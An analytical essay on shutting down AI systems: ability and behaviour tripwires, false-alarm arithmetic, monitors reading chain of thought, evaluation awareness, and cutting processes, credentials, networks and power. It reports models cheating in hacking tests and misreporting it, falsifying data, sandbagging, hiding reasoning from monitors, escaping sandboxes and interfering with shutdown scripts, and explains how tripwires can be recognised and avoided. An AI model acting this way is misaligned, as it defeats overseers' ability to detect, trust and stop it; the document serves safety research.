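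A tripwire on ability can fire much earlier, before the system has done anything wrong. The developer tests a model for a dangerous skill and takes precautions agreed in advance if the model has it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six such skills, including greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software vulnerabilities and automating AI research itself. There must be a plausible account of how the skill would lead to harm, and models must be able to plausibly acquire it fairly soon. The precautions must be hard enough to need planning, since developers can adopt easy ones at once. Karnofsky also looks for a non-trivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.

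His remaining condition is that the description of the skill should guide the design of a test. In 2024 most tests were far easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test is almost certainly below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it, so easy tests become less informative as models improve. Karnofsky would therefore describe the hardest test anyone could run in practice, which he calls a limit eval, and design cheaper tests that a model would have to pass on the way to it. A model that passed even the limit eval might still be unable to do the dangerous task, but no practical test would remain to show this, so the developer should act as though the model could do it.

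OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tested its forthcoming model Astra internally and said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The trigger was a failure to rule the capabilities out, so OpenAI did not have to wait for proof that Astra had them.

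Ability tripwires miss dangers that nobody listed and models that deliberately do badly on tests. They also don't show how a model will use an ability, so they can justify a pause in development but can't identify a particular run that has gone wrong. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving the system the goal of being shut down and a shutdown button it can reach only by hacking, so that it triggers the stop itself, but this depends on the system's motives.

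The third type of tripwire fires on signs inside the system, such as a plan to deceive its developers. Turchin compares it with the neutron detectors in a nuclear reactor, which trigger emergency rods when the neutron flux first rises, before the reaction has damaged the controls. He wants to detect what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, when a system that has seemed cooperative starts to work against its owners. Turchin argues that a system can't begin hiding its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision should be visible, though perhaps only for a millisecond. This tripwire would fire after the plan forms but before the system acts on it, and could catch a plan that uses only permitted actions.

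Turchin's argument assumes that the system makes such a decision in a form that somebody can read. But training might gradually teach a model to conceal things without the model ever thinking about hiding them. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design what these tripwires should contain, because most of the algorithms they would have to inspect did not exist. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A tripwire that relies on this text misses any plan that the model doesn't write down.

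### How many alarms are real

Dangerous runs are likely to be rare, and when they are, even an accurate tripwire produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a model carries out a million runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The tripwire detects 95% of the dangerous runs and fires wrongly on 0.1% of the harmless ones. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the later worked examples.)

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day.
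- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%.
- Chance of missing at least one dangerous run in a day: 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and on two days out of five at least one dangerous run gets past the tripwire. Over a week, the chance of missing at least one is about 97%. The calculation assumes the misses are independent, but they will cluster if one weakness in the tripwire lets a whole class of dangerous runs through.

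The share of real alarms depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common the danger is:

| Dangerous runs per million | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about half the alarms are real, but the tripwire still has a 40% chance each day of missing at least one dangerous run. To reduce that chance to 1%, it would have to detect 99.9% of dangerous runs.

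A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per step can still have a high rate per run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor fires at any step of a safe sequence, and an agent may take a hundred steps in one run. If a monitor wrongly fires on 0.1% of steps, independently each time, it will fire in nearly 10% of harmless hundred-step runs. Lowering that to 0.1% of runs would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per step.

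Detectors tested so far are still far from these rates. *StepShield* (2026) tested an AI model as a judge of whether agents had gone rogue. The judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were real. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic rate, but if only 10 in a million daily runs were dangerous, the same judge would raise about 56,000 false alarms a day and fewer than 10 real ones.

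Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors for agents that an attacker had redirected by planting instructions in the material they read. One of their detectors, given a random attacked session and a random harmless one, ranked the attacked session as more suspicious about 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which would make almost any detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be in use.

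Detectors may also fail in a new setting. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of agent runs did no better than chance on another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a detector became less accurate when the agent changed but the sample of trusted runs it used for comparison did not. Updating the sample restored its accuracy. Developers therefore need to recalibrate their tripwires when they change a model or its tools, and a guarantee based on last year's detection rate may no longer hold.

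Even measuring the rate of a rare failure is hard. A developer would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes reducing the number of runs by altering the model's weights so that the failure happens more often, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. Such estimates matter because even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur repeatedly when a billion people are running agents.

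Adding a second tripwire that uses different evidence can reduce errors, but operators have to choose which kind to reduce. Suppose a second check examines every alarm, confirms 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. False alarms fall to 10 a day and about 47% of the remaining alarms are real, but the daily chance of missing a dangerous run rises to 64%. If instead either of two independent tripwires can trigger a stop, each as good as the one in the example, the daily chance of a miss is lower than with one tripwire, at 2.5%, but there are twice as many false alarms. A second check that relies on similar evidence will help less. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that monitors often gave true and false alarms similar scores, so raising the threshold would discard both.

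Monitoring only the riskiest work may help more. If all 10 dangerous runs were among 10,000 that the developer could pick out in advance, the original tripwire would raise only 10 false alarms a day, and about half its alarms would be real. OpenAI's monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of what it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That cost is another reason to monitor only the riskiest work, though a dangerous run elsewhere would then set off no alarm.

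### Stopping automatically or calling a person

An alarm can halt the system by itself or call a person to decide. Investigating about 1,000 alarms a day for 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, or more than thirty people working eight-hour shifts. If a run does serious harm within ten minutes, the harm would be done before the investigation finished.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* notes that repeated false warnings also erode users' trust in a monitor and their willingness to act on the next alert. Babcock and colleagues feared that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms, "to disastrous effect". Even an alert that people receive may not end the run. One AI run continued after an alert on 27 June 2026.

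An automatic stop avoids the delay, but the disruption it causes depends on how much it shuts down. If each alarm in the example ended only the run that caused it, one harmless run in a thousand would fail, and most users could start again. The whole service would stop about every 86 seconds if each alarm shut it down.

About 99% of the alarms in the example are false, or about 105 for each real one. Stopping on every alarm is still worthwhile, on average, if a dangerous run would do more than 105 times as much damage as a false stop and the stop would prevent that damage. A run that might copy the model's weights to an outside server easily meets this condition, but one that might send a rude email probably does not.

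A good compromise is to suspend the run automatically and let a person decide whether it may resume. If the person is asleep or slow to respond, the run stays suspended. Wider stops need stronger evidence. One alarm might suspend a single run, while a sign that the system had altered the enforcer might stop every copy at once. Suspending an agent that controls machinery may be dangerous, so the automatic response would have to be an orderly shutdown that the operators had prepared.

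### When the system can recognise the wire

The detection rates so far assume that a system behaves the same whether or not it has noticed a tripwire. Suppose the system in the example recognises and avoids the tripwire in half of its dangerous runs. Detection falls from 95% to 47.5%, and missed runs rise from an average of one every two days to more than five a day. The operators would see fewer alarms, as they would if the system had become safer.

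Once a system can recognise a tripwire, not triggering it is weak evidence that the system is safe, although triggering it is still strong evidence of a problem. This difference grows as systems improve, because the most capable systems are the most likely to spot the tripwire, and they are also the ones operators most need to catch.

A system might learn about a tripwire by reading it, which is another reason to isolate the tripwire, or by remembering what ended its earlier runs, which is another reason to reset the system between tasks. It might also learn from published descriptions of similar tests. Publishing a test in full helps other researchers check it, but the text may end up in the training data of later models.

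It matters less if the system recognises a tripwire that covers the only route to the harm. If all traffic leaves through one gateway, a system that knows about the alarm there still can't send out a large file without setting it off, unless it finds another channel or a way to disguise the file. Knowing about the alarm may even deter it from trying. Secrecy is useful for a gateway alarm but essential for a honeypot, because a system that recognises the decoy can ignore it and go after something real. Ability tests are also vulnerable, since a model that recognises one can fail it deliberately and keep the ability.

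### Restarting after a trip

After a tripwire triggers a stop, the developer will usually want to fix the fault and carry on. But the fix could keep the tripwire from triggering again while leaving the fault in place.

In a simplified example, 10% of 1,000 newly trained models are bad in some way that matters, and a tripwire catches 90% of the bad ones with no false alarms. It catches 90 bad models and misses 10, which pass along with the 900 good ones. Of the 910 models that pass, 1.1% are bad.

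Now suppose that a bad model trips the wire and the developer retrains it. Suppose also that retraining fixes the fault half the time, hides it from the tripwire a quarter of the time and changes nothing in the remaining quarter. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 are fixed and pass, and 250 are still bad but pass because the fault is hidden. The last 250 are unchanged, and the tripwire misses 10% of them, so 25 more bad models pass. In all, 775 models pass and 275 of them, or 35%, are bad, compared with 1.1% of the models that pass the same test the first time.

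Nobody knows how often retraining hides a fault in practice, and the chance probably depends on the method. Using the tripwire's own signal as a training target looks especially risky, because it rewards a model for not triggering the tripwire, even if the fault remains. Discarding the model and training a new one avoids this pressure, but it won't help if the training method itself causes the fault. If every model made by that method is bad, each new one still has a 10% chance of going undetected, and after ten attempts there is a 65% chance that at least one has.

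A developer can keep some tests in reserve and never use them to guide training. Suppose a reserve test catches 80% of bad models, including 80% of those the tripwire misses, again with no false alarms. Among retrained models that pass both, the bad share falls from 35% to about 10%. If the developer retrains the failures until they pass the reserve test too, that test loses its value in the same way, so a developer needs several reserve tests and should expect to use them up.

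Before restarting, the developer should also preserve the weights and logs and work out why the tripwire fired. If the alarm was false, the developer needs to correct the tripwire but may not need to change the model. If the system got through a gap in its container, closing the gap does not push the model to hide anything, but the model may look for another gap. If training produced the fault, the developer needs evidence beyond the alarm having stopped that the new training removed the cause.

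ARC Evals (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly suggests setting the first ability threshold very conservatively and, if a model crosses it, pausing to develop better tests. It acknowledges that a developer under pressure to continue could design the new tests to give the result it wants, or game them. The safest remedy is to write down the conditions for restarting before a model crosses the threshold.

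Developers have had trouble setting standards for resuming after a pause. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that these standards often require only that risk be "reduced to an acceptable level", without defining "acceptable". The post describes a proposal by Alaga and Schuett as the closest to a real rule. Under the proposal, a developer must meet a stricter threshold to resume than the one that triggered the pause, so a marginal improvement isn't enough to restart a model. But the proposal doesn't define adequate safeguards for each ability. According to the post, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model after it had got around its sandbox, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring.

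People may also raise the threshold for a stop as they get used to what systems do. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, including apparently deceptive behaviour and a breakout from containment in a toy example. It argues that models have since met these conditions and that developers should respond as if they had committed to pausing at the time. An early list based on little evidence could have been too strict, but a developer that drops a condition should give a reason other than that a model has met it.

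OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 shows how a restart can work. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In the meantime, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 28 August it restarted the large run with new safety and security requirements in place.

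OpenAI therefore investigated and strengthened its safeguards before it restarted. But it set the higher standard during the pause, when it already knew which requirements it could meet soon and how much it was losing with each week of delay. Testing on smaller runs first was sensible, but those runs would not have revealed a fault that appears only at larger scale.

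## Monitoring when the evidence comes from the system itself

Operators need evidence of danger before they order a stop, and AI systems now produce much of that evidence. Agents generate far more text and activity than people can read, so a second model reviews it, often including the agents' own accounts of what they were doing, and passes on whatever looks suspicious. Operators may therefore have to decide based on evidence that the system helped to write and a similar system filtered, even if the system cannot reach the off-switch.

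OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors everything the model does with tools inside the company, including its written reasoning, and the monitoring system pages people who can stop the work. To measure how much monitoring could reveal about Astra's conduct, OpenAI used the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor.

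Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that relying on people to order a shutdown works only if they can judge well when to do so and then act on that judgment. He adds that people watching for dangerous thoughts or actions may not know what to look for, especially if the system wants to avoid detection. Outsiders also depend on the developer for records, so Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a shutdown decision must be based.

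### Which evidence the system can shape least

The table ranks six sources of evidence, starting with the one that a contained system has most trouble shaping.

| Evidence | What it shows | How the system could shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and network measurements | How hard the machines are working and how much data leaves them | By keeping its activity within the normal range |
| Logs on separate machines | Which commands ran, and when | By breaking into those machines |
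| The system's actions | What it did | By making harm look like routine work or an honest mistake |
| Its chain of thought | Sometimes, why it did it | By leaving out its reasons or rewording them |
| Its own reports | What it claims to have done | By answering falsely |
| Verdicts from models of the same family | Another model's reading of the other evidence | Through anything the other model reads, and through faults the two share |

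Operators usually learn what a system did from logs, so if the system can edit the logs, they can't be sure what it did. A verdict from a related model deserves the least trust because it is subject to any faults in the evidence that model read, as well as the model's own errors.

A 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how useful the top of this list can be. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking skills. Investigators then found that the agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The first clue was the network traffic, which did not depend on anything the agents said about themselves.

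However, a traffic meter shows only that data is moving, and it took an investigation to find out what the agents had been doing. Measurements that a system can't easily shape tend to reveal little about its intentions, and they may come late. The model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but the model may be able to shape that text because it writes it.

Operators can use both by setting different standards for stopping an agent and for calling off a stop. A confession in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to suspend it, because the agent has little to gain from inventing one. The agent's innocent explanation should not cancel an alarm from the network. If a meter shows a large transfer at three in the morning and the agent describes it as a backup, the operator should suspend the agent first and then check the destination without the agent's help.

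### What models report about their own conduct

AISI has also compared models' accounts of themselves with what they did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reviewed tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. Each task had rules about what the model could attack. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke those rules or went outside the task's scope to reach its goal. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

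The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested by the institute (AISI) tried to cheat at least some of the time, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI thinks the details of their training matter more than raw ability. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

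When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any when it cheated. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which a monitor reading that reasoning could have caught.

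AISI's count also depended on AI, because a language model labelled the runs. AISI refined the model to reduce false alarms and compared its labels with cases of cheating identified by hand. The model may still have missed some cheating, so the rates are minimums. The rates also come from hacking tests, where most of the task is getting around obstacles, and may not carry over to office work. The finding about self-reports is harder to dismiss because it concerns what models said after a monitor had found the cheating.

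False reports mainly delay the operator's response. People who rely on an agent's progress reports won't notice trouble until something outside those reports goes wrong, and by then the harm may already be done. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs when the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. But when someone asked follow-up questions after a falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim.

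A model can also keep an ability tripwire from firing by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI has found models can sometimes do this when prompted. OpenAI found that Astra could do it on instruction without the monitors noticing. Neither result shows that models sandbag without being told to. Still, a developer deciding whether to stop should treat a low score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because actions alone rarely reveal whether a failure was deliberate.

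### Reading a model's reasoning

The chain of thought can sometimes settle that question, which makes it the most useful evidence that a system writes about itself, but it has always been a doubtful basis for a guarantee. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo.

In August 2026, while many Astra workloads were still paused, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its monitoring of this text. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

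To measure this, OpenAI had Astra do a task and then asked the monitor a question with a known answer, such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's response. OpenAI gave the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything, and scored it on detecting real cases and avoiding false alarms. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when given only the reasoning. It also did worse on Astra when given everything, but better when given only the actions.

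Much of the decline came from Astra writing less. It often left out or played down the evidence that the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When it wrote more, most of the gap closed, but on two of the tasks its reasoning remained less revealing than Sol's. In one of these, planted material shifted its answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that material.

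A separate test measured whether a model can shape its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that intended to conceal something would need the same skill, though obeying a harmless instruction about style is not itself concealment. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, even against some of the monitors the company uses internally.

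OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. If a harmful task is hard enough to require written reasoning, that reasoning should still contain evidence for a monitor to find. This protection covers fewer tasks than it used to, because Astra can do much more without writing its reasoning down. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

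OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model was better aligned than Sol and that alignment matters more than monitoring. Part of its evidence is a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, and Astra's had become less revealing. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models misbehaved equally often. Nobody has shown that the monitor became that much less effective, but the flag counts can't rule it out.

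Other results are based on the models' actions and are more convincing. OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result covers only two planted services. The result is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in that situation, but weaker evidence of how Astra would behave if it had both the motive and the skill to hide something.

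The decline may continue for reasons that have little to do with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. Experts worried that other companies would take the technique further and produce models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the looped architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is still investigating what did. It has promised not to accept further decline past a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not say what the limit is. A guarantee that depends on reading the chain of thought should lapse when a new model crosses that limit, so the limit needs to be specified.

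### Tests that the model recognises

Developers also use tests to decide whether to stop or restart a system, but many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real interactions and asked them which were which. When one record of each kind was picked at random, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

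Models seem to reason about being evaluated more than before. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Those figures come from different models, and the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues mention other tests in which it reasoned about evaluation in up to a third of runs. They also cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI likewise found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as training to make them more capable continued.

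Researchers disagree about how much this changes behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harm and that adding awareness reduced it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model's remarks about being in a test had little effect on what it did. Such remarks may be a poor measure of awareness, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use at some stage of processing. According to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about evaluations may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions them.

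Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope, often after considering that the environment might be fake. The tests would reveal less about its real-world behaviour if it attacked only when it correctly believed this, but AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting. Operators should therefore not be reassured when they read "this is only a simulation" in an agent's reasoning.

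Evaluators have started to withhold judgment. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

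A developer can still learn something from tests that a model fails to recognise. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it is convinced the situation is real, and it mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use. A thousand independent tests would give a 63% chance of catching it at least once, and 3,000 would give a 95% chance. Repeating similar scenarios would not give these odds, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the rest.

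### Experiments on resisting shutdown

Test results are especially hard to interpret when the test is about shutdown itself. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI models, gave language models a few arithmetic problems to solve on a sandboxed computer. Partway through, they warned the model that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The model could let that happen and leave its work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script. In one version, they told it to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. OpenAI's o4-mini still interfered in 23.4% of 1,000 runs.

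A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, found a rate of about 15% in 100 runs of the same model. The gap between the two figures is about as large as chance would explain, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the behaviour does occur.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a drive for self-preservation. The model was told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without being told which took priority. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to put the shutdown first, the resistance disappeared. The replication also found no resistance in 100 runs with similar wording, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Wording also mattered in AISI's simulated hacking tests of Astra. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when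 the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly.

This is a strong objection to reading the experiment as evidence that models value their own survival. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI has similarly criticised many tests for scheming because they rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions. In this experiment, changing the instructions served as a control, and it made a large difference.

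Confusion about which instruction takes priority is a less comforting explanation for somebody who has to stop a system. Instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct, and o4-mini may have interfered just to finish its task. Developers can clarify which instruction takes priority in cases they foresee, but an agent on a long project will meet conflicts that its instructions don't cover. If a monitor detects the agent altering a shutdown script, the operator should stop it without waiting to find out whether it was confused.

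The script was also accessible to the model. An operator should have been able to stop all 1,000 runs by cutting the computer's power from outside, whatever the model was trying to do.

### Relying on checkers

A control protocol is meant to let people get useful work from a model they do not trust while limiting the harm it can do, even if it is trying to cause harm. This depends on checkers that can still recognise harmful work as the model improves and that do not collude with it. OpenAI's coding tool has a simple version, in which a second model can block certain commands before they run.

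A checker is probably most likely to side with the model it checks when both come from the same family. Similar training may have given them the same blind spots (a common-cause failure), and a fault that led one to act badly could lead the other to excuse it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor in OpenAI's measurements of Astra, attacked the forbidden target in more than half of its own runs. Its alignment therefore gives little reason to trust its verdicts, though this does not prove that it would overlook an attack by Astra.

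The limited evidence on family bias is mildly encouraging. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether samples of one another's work came from a test or from real use, with about 50 samples for each pairing. On a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (test), models gave an average of 0.498 to samples from their own family and 0.521 to samples from others. The difference is small, but judging whether a conversation looks like a test gives a model no opportunity to cover for another model in its family. A study of whether models excuse each other's misconduct would be more useful to someone relying on their verdicts to decide when to shut a system down.

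In the meantime, developers can use a checker from another company and test it by planting runs they know are harmful and counting how many it flags. The planted runs have to look real, because the checker may be as good at recognising tests as the model it monitors.

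## Cutting off processes, credentials, networks, chips and power

Operators can cut off a system's computation at several layers, from a command that ends one program at the top to a breaker that cuts power to a whole building at the bottom. The lower layers rely less on software that the system may have altered, but using them also stops more of other people's work.

| Layer | Who controls it | Typical time to act | What else stops | What could restart the system |
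|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Whoever runs the machine | Under a second | Very little | Software that relaunches failed programs |
| Credentials | The owner of each account | Seconds, or until the credential expires | Anything that shares the login | A second login |
| Network | Whoever runs the network | Seconds | Everything else on the link | Another route, or a reconnection |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes | The customer's other work | An account with another provider |
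| Chips | Whoever issues their licences | Up to the length of the licence | All work on those chips | A stolen or forged licence |
| Power | The site or the electricity company | Immediate at the breaker, longer from the grid | The whole site, monitors included | Machines that start when power returns |

### Why ending the process may not be enough

The model behind an agent often runs on another company's machines, so an operator who ends the agent's process usually stops only the program that carries out the model's requests. That program may already have launched other programs, scheduled a job for later or started a second agent, and ending it does not stop these. Many servers also run a supervisor, which restarts programs that crash. Unless someone has changed its settings, the supervisor will treat the stop as a crash and may restart the agent within seconds.

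In its interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the agency's warning that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Operators may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt the agent's communication with the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

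The three cuts stop different things. Cutting off the model keeps the agent from working out a next step, but a script it has already written can still use the network. A network cut stops that script from reaching anyone else's systems, but if the model runs on the agent's own machine, the agent can still change files there. A firewall on separate equipment can enforce a network cut even after an agent has taken over the machine it runs on, when a command to end the process might no longer work.

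The number of links to close depends on how the operator set up the agent. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. An agent at level 1 can reach the whole internet, one at level 2 only approved destinations, and one at level 3 only the service that runs its model. Closing that single link at level 3 cuts the agent off from both the model and the outside world. At level 4 the model runs inside the sandbox with no external access, so operators have to stop the process or the machine. Giving the agent its own hardware, the strictest setting on a similar NCSC scale for computing, helps in that case because operators can switch the machine off without stopping anyone else's work.

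Cutting the network connection also can't undo what the agent has already sent. Heaton points out that even fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset at the other end.

### Revoking credentials

The NCSC advises giving every agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task needs. Heaton writes that operators can then tell which agent did something odd and switch off only that one. If ten agents share a login, revoking it stops all ten, so an operator may hesitate to revoke it.

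Revoking a credential may not end access at once. Some services check with the issuer every time someone uses a credential, but others accept a signed pass until it expires, so a pass with eight hours left may keep working for eight hours after the owner cancels the account behind it. The NCSC therefore recommends the shortest lifetime the work allows. It also suggests a proxy, a program between the agent and the service, that adds the credential to each request. The agent never holds the credential, so it can't copy it, and closing the proxy ends the agent's access.

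Operators also need a complete list of what to revoke, which can include API keys (passwords that programs use), logged-in sessions and permissions that other services have granted. An agent with enough authority could create another account for itself, which would stay open after operators revoked the original login. Teams should also settle before deployment who approves an agent's access and who can stop it, according to earlier NCSC advice reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

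### Asking the cloud provider, or cutting the power

If an agent has taken over its operator's own management software, the cloud provider may still be able to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rates the provider's powers as deployable now. Providers already suspend accounts and limit how many accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) a customer may use. However, a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a provider has no control over machines that a company owns. Suspending an account may also stop the customer's monitors and cut off access to its logs, so the monitors and logs should be in a separate account.

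Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to restricting AI at the data-centre level. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. They give software restrictions and special mechanisms on chips their lowest readiness rating.

A breaker at the site works whatever the software is doing. Cutting the supply from the grid is less certain, because data centres have backup batteries and generators that somebody would also have to disable. An abrupt power cut also erases the machines' working memory, which may include the best evidence of what the system was doing. Many servers restart when power returns, so the site needs to lock the breaker open, as electricians do during repairs, until someone has removed the agent from the startup routine. Barnett and colleagues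 mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a possible last resort if a system has spread to ordinary computers. That would also cut the normal supply to homes, hospitals and water pumps in the area.

### Making silence mean stop

All these cuts depend on someone reaching the right switch. A machine that stops only on a signal keeps running if the controller or the link fails, or if the receiver does not act on the signal.

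A licence lets a machine run for a limited time. The machine halts when the licence expires unless new permission has arrived, so nobody has to reach it to stop it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that applies a train's brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that stolen AI chips need such a switch because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place.

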